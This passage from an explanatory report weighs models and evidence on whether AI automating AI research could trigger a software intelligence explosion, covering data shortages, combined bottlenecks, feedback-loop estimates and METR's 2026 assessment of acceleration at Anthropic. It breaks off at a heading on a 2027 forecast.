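The table shows results for r = 2, λ = 1 and a first doubling of software efficiency that would take 12 months without a data shortage. In the last two rows, a shortage makes the first doubling take 50% longer, and the factor by which the shortage lengthens each doubling then rises by 20% or 50% with each doubling.

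| Effect of data shortages | Months for each of the first four doublings | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 31 |
| Constant: every doubling takes 50% longer | 18, 12.7, 9, 6.4 | 46 |
| Factor rises by 20% per doubling | 18, 15.3, 13, 11 | 57 |
| Factor rises by 50% per doubling | 18, 19.1, 20.3, 21.5 | 79 |

Progress keeps speeding up as long as the factor rises per doubling by less than 41% when r is 2, 22% when r is 1.4, or 12% when r is 1.2. One part of Davidson's claim can also hold without the other. If the factor rises by 20%, progress still accelerates, but the first six doublings take 74 months instead of 36.

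The handicap might grow because better demonstrations need more thinking, or because the remaining research problems take longer to check. Both would be harder to do with a fixed stock of chips. The handicap might also shrink, because more efficient software reduces the compute needed for each demonstration and more capable AI should write better tasks. No published measurement shows which effect is stronger.

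Davidson also considers a model in which the ceiling helps acceleration. If data gets gradually harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling, this has already slowed past progress slightly each year. That extra slowdown would end once AI passed the ceiling, so r would be higher than historical estimates suggest. Davidson thinks an abrupt change is more likely, because constructing better data from scratch is a different task from collecting it. The gradual model also assumes that difficulty stops rising beyond the ceiling, which is the point in dispute.

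Recent progress gives Davidson some support, because data in many fields is already near the ceiling and software progress there may not have slowed. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and it attributes the growth in their abilities to better algorithms and reinforcement learning. But AI companies were also buying much more expert work, and if they needed it to keep up the pace, the handicap was already growing. Some of the money, however, went on teaching models new kinds of office work, which is weak evidence about the cost of improving AI research.

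Davidson accepts that a large part of the measured gains in training efficiency behind estimates of r may have come from better data. Suppose half did. If AI can keep improving data above the ceiling, even if each improvement takes some fixed multiple of the resources it used to, r stays the same. If those improvements stop, r falls by half, just as it would if half of past progress had depended on growing training runs. The constant-handicap argument therefore holds only if AI keeps finding better data indefinitely.

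### Critics who expect a longer delay

Reed doubts that automating AI research would quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything. He argues that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that for most work it has nothing to practise on. Programming is unusual because the text programmers leave behind is the work itself. Most other writing only describes work, so learning from it is like learning chess from commentary without seeing the games. Reed writes, "There is no Github for closing a Series B", meaning that no public archive shows, step by step, how founders raise money from investors.

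Better sample efficiency wouldn't help a learner that has no relevant examples. Reed thinks simulation would fail too, because an AI can't judge its success at tasks it doesn't yet understand, and because customers reveal what they want only when they face a real choice. He concludes that companies will have to deploy AI throughout the economy to get the data.

That is a strong objection to the idea that AI could master every profession from inside a data centre, but a weaker one to a software intelligence explosion, which needs only AI that is very good at AI research. Reed told Transformer that AI research has the same problem, because it includes skills people learn through experience, such as coordinating dozens of projects and running enormous computing clusters. He also thinks that even a very good automated researcher would be poor at inventing new approaches. He therefore expects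 small delays here too, like those in his example of recording TSMC's employees.

Peter McIntyre's doubts come from his experience making training data. His company, Trajectory Labs, builds practice environments for several leading AI companies, including some that train models to resist hidden malicious instructions. Writing those tasks takes experts in attacking AI systems, and McIntyre says the number of top experts available to hire is limited. He warns that companies that hurry will "just produce slop". His experience shows that human expertise limits the supply of such tasks now. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if AI could write and check the tasks itself, and McIntyre accepts that the limits could eventually change.

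Patel argues that current models acquire skills one at a time, each from the work of at least hundreds of experts. As further evidence that data drives progress, he cites an estimate that openly available models trail the best private ones by only about four months. Competitors can train on a leading model's answers more easily than they can copy its unpublished training methods. In his 2025 essay, Patel also questioned why companies were spending so much to build individual skills into models if AI that learns as people do was close. Companies might want the revenue sooner, so their spending is weak evidence of what they expect.

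Patel agrees that inefficient learning can still be worthwhile, because a company trains a model once and then uses the skill in billions of sessions. He leaves open whether AI that learns so inefficiently could solve the research problems involved in making AI learn as humans do. Davidson's forecast depends on AI being able to solve them. But he also accepts that data shortages might significantly delay the full automation of AI research, so he and his critics disagree less about the years before an explosion than about what follows.

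Davidson's argument about work outside AI companies relies on the difference between a trained model and a method of learning. A network trained to play chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's method was used to train networks for both games. An AI with an efficient method would still need examples of each job, and he calculates that recordings of 1,000 people working for four months would supply more than 300 years of experience. Many employers would refuse to share these recordings with a company that might sell the resulting skills to their competitors. Davidson expects exclusive contracts and competition to overcome most of this resistance, and guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

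He also proposes a way to test whether methods of learning transfer so well. Researchers would develop a more efficient learning method on coding and mathematics, then try it on very different digital tasks, such as the game World of Warcraft, specialist accounting software and government computer systems. If it worked there, it would seem much less likely that every skill will need its own mass of expert examples, as Patel expects. The test would provide less evidence about Reed's objection, because all of these tasks already exist in a form that a computer can practise.

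## What the limits imply when they are combined

Several limits together might prevent an intelligence explosion even if none of them could alone. Better software leads to more capable models, and more capable models lead to more research, which improves software again. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strength of this loop is the product of the elasticities of its links, so weaknesses at different points multiply. If each of three links passes on 80% of a gain, a 1% improvement leads to a further improvement of only about 0.5% after one pass around the loop.

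### Several mild limits in one example

In the Jones equation, r measures the strength of the feedback loop after accounting for rising difficulty, so any other weakness in the loop multiplies r by a number below 1.

Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.5, so that r is 2, and that a company with a fixed stock of chips would need 12 months for its first doubling of software efficiency. It also faces three other limits, with values chosen for illustration:

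- Experiment compute: labour's exponent is one third, and the number of experiments each chip can run grows half as fast as the number of AI researchers. This multiplies r by two thirds.
- Scale dependence: a quarter of past doublings of efficiency happened only because training runs were growing. This multiplies r by three quarters.
- Data: a tenth of the remaining doublings came from improvements in training data that stop at the human-quality ceiling. This multiplies r by 0.9.

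Together they reduce r from 2 to 0.9, so progress slows down.

| Limits that apply | r | Months for each of the first four doublings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising difficulty only | 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 31 |
| Also experiment compute | 1.33 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | 41 |
| Also scale dependence | 1.5 | 16, 12.7, 10.1, 8 | 47 |
| Also data | 1.8 | 13.3, 9.8, 7.2, 5.3 | 36 |
| All of them | 0.9 | 17.8, 18.7, 19.7, 20.7 | 77 |
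| All of them, with a weaker limit on experiments | 1.08 | 17.8, 17.1, 16.4, 15.7 | 67 |

None of the three limits brings r below 1 on its own. Experiment compute and scale dependence together bring it to exactly 1, and adding the small data limit brings it below 1. In the last row, the number of experiments per chip grows 70% as fast as the number of AI researchers instead of half as fast. That change alone raises r to 1.08, and progress speeds up again.

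Raising r from 0.9 to 1.08 makes little difference at first, since four doublings take 67 months instead of 77. But after 20 doublings, the next one would take only about 8 months instead of about 50. Observers could therefore watch the loop for years without being sure which side of the threshold it was on.

Multiplying the limits is correct only if they don't overlap. If better data helped mainly in large training runs, the example would count some of the lost progress twice.

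The economic loops, in which AI's revenue buys chips and data, could also make up for a small shortfall. Cunningham and colleagues show that these loops add to the software loop, but have not estimated by how much. In the example where r is 0.9, a contribution of just over 0.1 would be enough. The real contribution depends on five more elasticities, including how much revenue rises with capability.

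### Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of the loop

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of whether the software loop was strong enough to sustain itself. They measured capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and multiplied three numbers:

- the returns to research, which are about 1 on their figures
- the increase in research effort from each extra ECI point
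- the increase in ECI from better software, which they put at 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency

The 6.5 comes from a line fitted to the scores and training compute of many models. Using this figure requires assuming that a gain in software efficiency raises the score as much as an equal proportional increase in training compute. That assumption may be wrong if improvements depend on scale.

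The second number, how much each extra ECI point raises research productivity, was almost unknown, so they calculated how large it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. One divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, so each point has to make research at least 15% more productive. This is because gaining one point takes roughly 15% more effective compute, and with a fixed stock of chips, all of that has to come from software. If the returns to research are 1, keeping up the pace after a 15% improvement in software takes about 15% more research effort, so a model that is one point better has to supply at least that much.

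For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. By this calculation, Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues looked at a longer period to see how close Anthropic was. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the loop was about 0.6 times as strong as it needed to be.

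Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it comes from staff judging their own productivity. It also measures the effect on people's work, but research depends on computing power too. Both problems suggest the true number was below 9%.

But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they expect the effect to have grown. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The gain would be 6% per point in the first period and 19% per point in the second, and the second figure is above the threshold. The survey and the benchmark scores can't rule out this pattern.

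The threshold is just as uncertain. With the highest estimate of software progress, tenfold a year, it would fall to 7%, so the loop would already sustain itself at 9%. If research effort had grown fivefold a year instead of threefold, the threshold would rise to about 23%. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so effort may well be growing faster than before.

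In a note published by METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They do not find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calibration's inputs also predate METR's November report on Anthropic's faster progress. According to Salvaggio, that report attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

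The calculation leaves out another loop: better software lets finished models run on less compute, so the same chips can do more research. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could push the total above 1 even if the main one falls short. They doubt that it is strong at present, citing an experiment in which METR had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but progress largely stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated labour cost of $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' results come from a single run on one well-studied task, so they are weak evidence of how quickly extra AI labour stops helping in other research.

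### How the same model can give a much weaker loop

Naam uses Cunningham and colleagues' model to estimate that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. This implies a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 instead of 0.6. If the other two numbers stay the same, each ECI point adds only about 1.5–3% to research effort.

The model gives this result if AI workers account for a tenth of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues describe a way to estimate the missing number from budgets instead of surveys. Older estimates of the trade-off between training and running models imply that one extra ECI point is worth about as much as 15–30% more AI workers. If a company divides its budget efficiently, total research effort rises by that percentage multiplied by AI workers' share of research spending. Nobody outside the companies knows the real share, but at 10% the gain would be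 1.5–3% per point, which is a tenth to a fifth of the threshold.

Adjusting the survey figure gives a similar result. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, making researchers four times as productive raises total effort by only about 60%. That is 2.9% per ECI point, which makes the loop about five times too weak. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, smaller than those reported by Anthropic's staff. With a twofold gain, the loop would be almost 11 times too weak.

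Naam's estimate is plausible for a period in which AI does a small part of the research. It is less useful as a forecast, because the loop gets stronger as companies give AI more of the work. If a gain of one ECI point has the same effect as adding 30% more AI workers, the loop sustains itself once those workers account for about half of research spending. If the effect is only 15%, the loop falls just short of sustaining itself even when all research spending goes to AI workers. Naam warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

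### Tadepalli's two conditions

Cunningham and colleagues use one number for everything that better AI adds to research. Tadepalli's October 2026 model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from AI's research output per unit of compute. In his model, an explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and rapid progress in one cannot make up for slow progress in the other.

The tasks that only people can do limit how productive research can become, however much AI labour a company has. Tadepalli assumes that tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61. If people must do half the tasks, unlimited AI labour can make research about 6 times as productive as it would be without AI. If they must do a quarter, the limit is about 35 times. AI that learns to do new tasks raises this limit, but only more efficient software increases the number of AI workers.

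#### Research output per unit of compute

For each condition, Tadepalli calculates a return that works like r and must be above 1. The return for research output per unit of compute is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labour. His pooled estimate is that efficiency rises 2.5-fold a year. Research labour grows about 2.4-fold a year, so the return is 1.07. At that return, each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed to keep up the pace.

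The 2.5-fold figure pools four sources. The one that measures the cost of running models would alone give a return of about 1.36. Another, which counts only scale-independent improvements, would alone give about 0.1. The pooled figure therefore already partly accounts for scale dependence.

#### The share of tasks AI can do

Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon to estimate how fast AI takes over new tasks. The time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. On METR's tests, this horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more compute.

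He then estimates how research work is divided between short and long tasks, using the time people needed for 96 of METR's tasks. On his figures, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that previously only people could do. Software progress alone would cut the human-only share by more than two thirds each year. Because the tasks are complements, even a modest fall in this share raises the ceiling a lot, and the return comes to 3.45.

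This condition holds by a wide margin. If AI's output on one task could not make up at all for a shortage on another, the return would fall to about 1.35, still above 1. If time horizons doubled every 15 months instead of every 131 days, the return would be about 1.

However, METR's tests may be a poor guide to real research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on those tests with measurements of AI's work inside two companies. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the forecast length was 33 times what OpenAI measured and 41 times what Google measured. A constant gap of this kind would not affect Tadepalli's estimate, which depends only on how fast the time horizon grows. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly than forecast between June and October. If that continued, the return could be far below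 3.45.

#### What the simulations found

Both returns are very uncertain. In Tadepalli's simulations, 95% of the efficiency results lay between 0.45 and 2.52, and 95% of the task-share results lay between 0.60 and 8.22.

| Conditions met | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both, so progress keeps speeding up | 49% |
| Only the share of tasks AI can do | 37% |
| Only research output per unit of compute | 7% |
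| Neither | 7% |

The return on efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of simulations, so an explosion is more likely to be limited by the amount of research AI gets from each chip than by the growth in its range of skills. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence.

His model also omits experiment and training compute, and including them would only have to lower his central estimate for efficiency by 7% to bring it below 1. If scarce experiments cut the return by a third, as in the combined example, the estimate would fall to 0.71. Judging from the range of his results, efficiency would then meet its condition in about 22% of simulations instead of 56%.

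Other omissions could make Tadepalli's model underestimate the speed of progress. AI that became much better than any human at choosing research directions might speed up progress enormously, but Tadepalli counts this only as a gain in efficiency on that task. He also assumes that AI never takes over every task, so the model doesn't apply to research after full automation.

### How much progress could fit into a year

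In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) start where Tadepalli's model stops, with a company that has just automated all of its AI research. They assume the company replaces each researcher with 30 equally able AI workers, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, so research labour grows 900-fold while the stock of chips stays fixed. Their simulations vary three main inputs: the size of the initial speed-up in progress, whether progress then keeps speeding up, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits.

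Software progress is assumed to start at 2 to 32 times its recent pace, with a median of 8. This is much less than the 900-fold increase in labour because experiment compute doesn't grow. Five AI researchers who considered the same scenario estimated, on average, that AI progress as a whole would be 5 times faster, which is equivalent to about 10 times for software. Similarly, if labour's exponent is one third, 900 times the labour raises research effort about tenfold.

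After the initial speedup, whether progress keeps accelerating depends on r. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2, and these values already allow for the fixed stock of chips. In about 60% of their simulations, progress keeps accelerating, at least for a while.

| Amount of recent AI progress | Chance that it fits into a year | Chance that it fits into four months |
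|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

A year of AI progress includes gains from both more computing power and better software. Davidson and Houlden assume that each has recently contributed half, so three years of AI progress from software alone would take six years' worth of software progress. The median initial speedup would therefore produce four years of AI progress in one year, even without further acceleration. The first row of the table depends mostly on this initial jump. Ten years of progress in one year would usually also need sustained acceleration.

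These probabilities apply only after full automation. In August 2025, METR asked forecasters how likely the growth of effective compute was to triple by 2029, whatever the cause. The median answer was 20% among AI experts and 8% among superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions.

Davidson and Houlden also model the end of the acceleration. They assume that software can improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten after full automation, and that r falls by the same amount with each doubling until it reaches zero at the limit. Progress stops speeding up when r falls below 1, which can happen long before software reaches the limit. The next table shows how much software would improve before r falls below 1 if the limit were 10 factors of ten away.

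| r at the start | Share of the possible doublings completed when progress stops speeding up | Improvement in software by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | about 46-fold |
| 1.5 | 33% | about 2,200-fold |
| 2 | 50% | 100,000-fold |
| 3.6 | 72% | about 17 million-fold |

Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls steadily, so with their median r of 1.2, acceleration would end fairly early, although software would keep improving quickly for some time afterwards. They say this assumption could be too pessimistic or too optimistic. If r stayed constant until software was close to the limit, acceleration would last much longer.

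Their range for r is not separately reduced for scale dependence or data. With the values from the combined example, those limits would reduce the median from 1.2 to 0.81, so progress would slow from the start, though it could still be very fast. Suppose software efficiency had been doubling every eight months before automation, and the two limits also cut the initial speedup from 8 times to 5.4. If labour's exponent is one third and λ is 1, efficiency would double almost seven times in the first year, making software more than 100 times as efficient. At the old pace, it would become less than three times as efficient in a year.

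Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers. They are more confident that AI progress could easily average more than three times its recent speed over a year, but that it would not reach 30 times that speed without a major new approach to AI.

### What each model holds fixed

The three calculations seem to disagree partly because they describe different stages of automation and leave out different limits.

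| Model | Held fixed | Allowed to improve | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' estimate | Human researchers, chips and data | Software efficiency and model capability | Revenue that buys chips and data, and savings from running models more efficiently |
| Tadepalli | Human researchers and the chips that run AI workers | Research output per unit of compute and the share of tasks AI can do | Experiment compute, training compute and full automation |
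| Davidson and Houlden | All chips | Software efficiency and the amount of AI labour | New chips, and pauses for people to check the work |

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI was adding to research in 2025 and 2026, while people still did much of the work. Davidson and Houlden ask what would happen after AI had taken over the research completely. The loop could therefore be too weak for an intelligence explosion now but become strong enough as AI does more of the research. Tadepalli's model covers this transition, but has to rely on growth rates from the past few years, when AI did little of the research.

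All three calculations hold the stock of chips fixed. Companies would almost certainly keep buying chips, so the calculations are conservative about the total speed of progress. But adding the recent growth of chips to these results would not give a self-sustaining rate of progress. If progress sped up only because factories kept delivering more chips, it would slow again when deliveries slowed.

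The models also assume that better software feeds back into research as soon as it exists, with no delay in the loop. In Tadepalli's model, any sustained acceleration makes the level of technology infinite in finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that this is harder to achieve than these economic models suggest, because every turn of the loop takes time. In a large class of cases, growth is faster than exponential but the level of technology stays finite at every date. Davidson and Houlden tested one source of delay, the time needed to retrain models, and their main conclusion did not change.

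## What has been measured inside AI companies

The estimates so far rely mostly on what outsiders can work out about AI companies. In 2026 the evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published the study in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The evaluators interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.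 The evaluators could not search the company's systems freely, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic denied some of their requests for data.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes scores for its unreleased models. METR compared the period since October 2025 with the 19 months before it.

| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
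|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also warns that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, and that Anthropic's models now score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks. The index covers only well-specified tasks, so it is a poor guide to progress on work that has no clear right answer.

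METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but is substantially uncertain about this. Other factors probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025. Researchers described "signs of life", but AI was not yet making highly significant contributions entirely on its own to the most important parts of model training, so the speedup came mainly from AI helping people.

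*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This finding bears directly on the three limits, but outsiders can't check it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the various bottlenecks. The finding also covers only a year, a short period in which Anthropic expects to keep adding chips.

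Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures from training, and details of AI's own contribution. METR said much of this material had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the 80% figure, though they can see the range of estimates behind the doubling.

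In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but it matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

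### Other signs of faster research

Anthropic reported in June that a typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of their value. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that this increase implies coding agents more than doubled researchers' total output, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

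The fourfold gain that Cunningham and colleagues used comes from a March poll of 130 of Anthropic's research staff. Respondents compared their output using Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, with what they could do without any AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat smaller. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report that relied on a staff survey and found that the survey provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

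Tests on fixed tasks avoid this problem. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These speedups depend on how inefficient the original program is, so they don't measure how much faster real training has become.

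In November, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) described a small randomised pilot trial. Each participant had eight hours to speed up a program that further trains a language model, and worked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Both groups had AI, so this is the gain from a better model, not the full gain from using AI. The pilot covered only one task, on which progress was easy to measure.

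AI's research judgement is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another model, which was shown how the work turned out, compared their answers with the researcher's choice. It judged the best model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it judged the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

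METR found a similar difference between measurable work and judgement. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's time-horizon tests (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when the researchers asked models to design new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If the gains came mainly from reinforcement learning, they would show this pattern.

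Faster coding has also created new delays. Anthropic says its staff now produce code faster than people can review it and have more ideas than the company can pursue, so the gain in research output is probably smaller than the gain on any one task.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates the size of that productivity gain. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

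The first part of the calculation separates the contributions of software and training compute. Suppose each used to add one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If the total rises to four while training compute still adds one, software has to add three, which is three times its earlier rate. If software instead used to supply two thirds of progress, it would have to advance 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

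The need for experiments raises the labour requirement further. Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas formula in which labour and experiment compute have equal weight, so research effort rises with the square root of labour. Making software progress two to three times as fast would then take four to nine times as much labour.

Rising difficulty adds to this, because faster progress uses up the easier discoveries sooner. Suppose software efficiency used to triple every year and now grows ninefold every year, which is twice as fast. After six months, software is 3 times as efficient as at the start, compared with 1.7 times at the old pace. If λ and β are both 1, each percentage gain then takes 1.7 times as much effort as it would have at the old pace. Keeping up the doubled pace therefore takes about 3.5 times the effort that the old trend would have supplied, rather than twice as much. Labour has to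 be 12 times as productive, rather than 4 times.

Cotra estimates that researchers are about ten times as productive, though it could be substantially more or less. The result is very sensitive to the inputs. If software progress in the example had been three times as fast for six months, labour would have to be 81 times as productive. That is hard to believe, which suggests that research gets harder more slowly than in the example, that the full speedup is more recent, or that something besides AI labour contributed.

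A tenfold gain here means that every researcher does everything, including thinking, reading and writing, ten times as fast, not that each has a team of ten. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines the gain similarly, as the speedup without AI that a company would value as much as its AI tools, and judges even a fourfold gain very unlikely with Mythos. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff now informally report gains of about 12 times. That fits the estimate well, but METR has warned against relying on self-reports.

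### Whether extra chips deserve some of the credit

Cotra's calculation assumes that experiment compute kept growing at its old pace. The economist Tadepalli disputes this assumption in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026). If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong incentive to give them more chips. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in experiment compute.

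Tadepalli uses a formula that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research proposed:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If AI makes labour K times as productive and the company also raises experiment compute K-fold, progress becomes K times as fast. Measured in doublings, labour accounts for 55% of that gain and compute for 45%. If the two together account for 80% of the acceleration, which is METR's figure, then AI accounts for 44%, experiment compute for 36%, and other causes for the remaining 20%.

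Tadepalli's assumption also greatly reduces the productivity gain that Cotra's argument requires. Under his formula, doubling the speed of software progress with no extra experiment compute would take 3.5 times as much labour, and tripling it would take 7.4 times as much. If experiment compute rises in proportion, doubling the speed would take only twice as much labour and tripling it three times as much, before allowing for rising difficulty.

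The obvious reply is that chips are scarce. Anthropic would have to buy more of them at rising prices or take them from customers and training runs. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary, reports how Tadepalli answers this and two other objections:

- If extra compute gets more expensive, AI deserves more of the credit. But it would deserve 80% only if the cost of adding compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling.
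- Anthropic may have been slow to move its chips. But for AI to deserve 80%, the company would have had to make less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year, which Tadepalli finds hard to believe.
- Labour might matter more than the formula assumes. But METR's figure would need a labour exponent of about 0.9, while AI companies spend more on research compute than on staff.

These answers describe what a well-run company would do, not what Anthropic did. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* finds rapid growth in the company's spending, but steady growth would not explain why progress sped up. If total compute grew fourfold in a year, experiment compute would reach twice that trend only if its share of the chips doubled. At OpenAI in 2024, experiments already took about 64% of compute. A company that started from there could raise the share by at most 56%,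 by using all its compute for experiments. Anthropic may have started with a smaller share.

Figures for experiment compute over the past two years would largely settle the question. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers publish how they allocate their compute, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. But a snapshot can't show whether experiment compute grew faster after October 2025 than before. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities during METR's assessment.

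METR and Tadepalli may partly be answering different questions. If Anthropic added chips only because AI had given its researchers more to test, most of the acceleration would not have happened without AI, and METR could reasonably credit AI with it. But in a software intelligence explosion the stock of chips is fixed, so only the part of the acceleration that came from labour would still occur in full.

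### What the doubling implies about each link in the loop

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three links. More capable models supply more research labour, more labour produces more research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. He asks how much the METR report should change his view of each link.

His view changes most on how much research labour better models supply. A moderate rise in the ECI came with a large increase in research labour, so he now thinks the link between the two is much stronger than he had believed.

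How much research effort extra labour produces depends on experiments. Davidson argues that extra labour roughly doubled the pace of progress without running into a shortage of compute, which rules out the strictest views of how much compute limits progress. To show how far this reasoning extends, the table gives the increase in labour that would make software progress two or three times as fast if experiment compute stayed on its old trend. The figures are for a case where labour and compute start with equal weights, λ is 1, and difficulty doesn't rise.

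| ρ | Highest possible speedup | Labour for twice the pace | Labour for three times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times | unlimited | impossible |
| −0.4 | 5.7 times | 5 times | 22 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times | 4.5 times | 12 times |
| 0 | none | 4 times | 9 times |

A doubling of overall progress is very hard to explain if ρ is −1, because software progress must then have more than doubled, but it is compatible with every other row. At −0.4, the value taken from US manufacturing, further gains in labour would soon achieve very little. Davidson has always considered shortages that appear later the most plausible kind.

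Even the case against early shortages depends on his claim that the growth of labour accelerated while the growth of compute did not. Tadepalli challenged that claim in a post published two weeks later. If AI labour and experiment compute both doubled relative to their old trends, research effort would double whatever the value of ρ, so the result would not be evidence against a strict limit.

Davidson also accepts that much progress may still depend on ever larger training runs. Anthropic's runs kept growing during the period METR studied, so the acceleration doesn't show what would happen if they stopped growing. METR found no foreseeable bottleneck, which Davidson treats as some evidence against this limit.

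He becomes only slightly more optimistic about the final link, from effort to better models. Part of the recent speedup came from reinforcement learning, which made progress easier for a given amount of research. People who doubt that AI caused the speedup should change their minds more about this link, because something must have made research more productive.

Davidson concludes that AI will probably automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but that it "still could go either way" whether progress would then keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Even if it does not, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

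### A forecast for 2027

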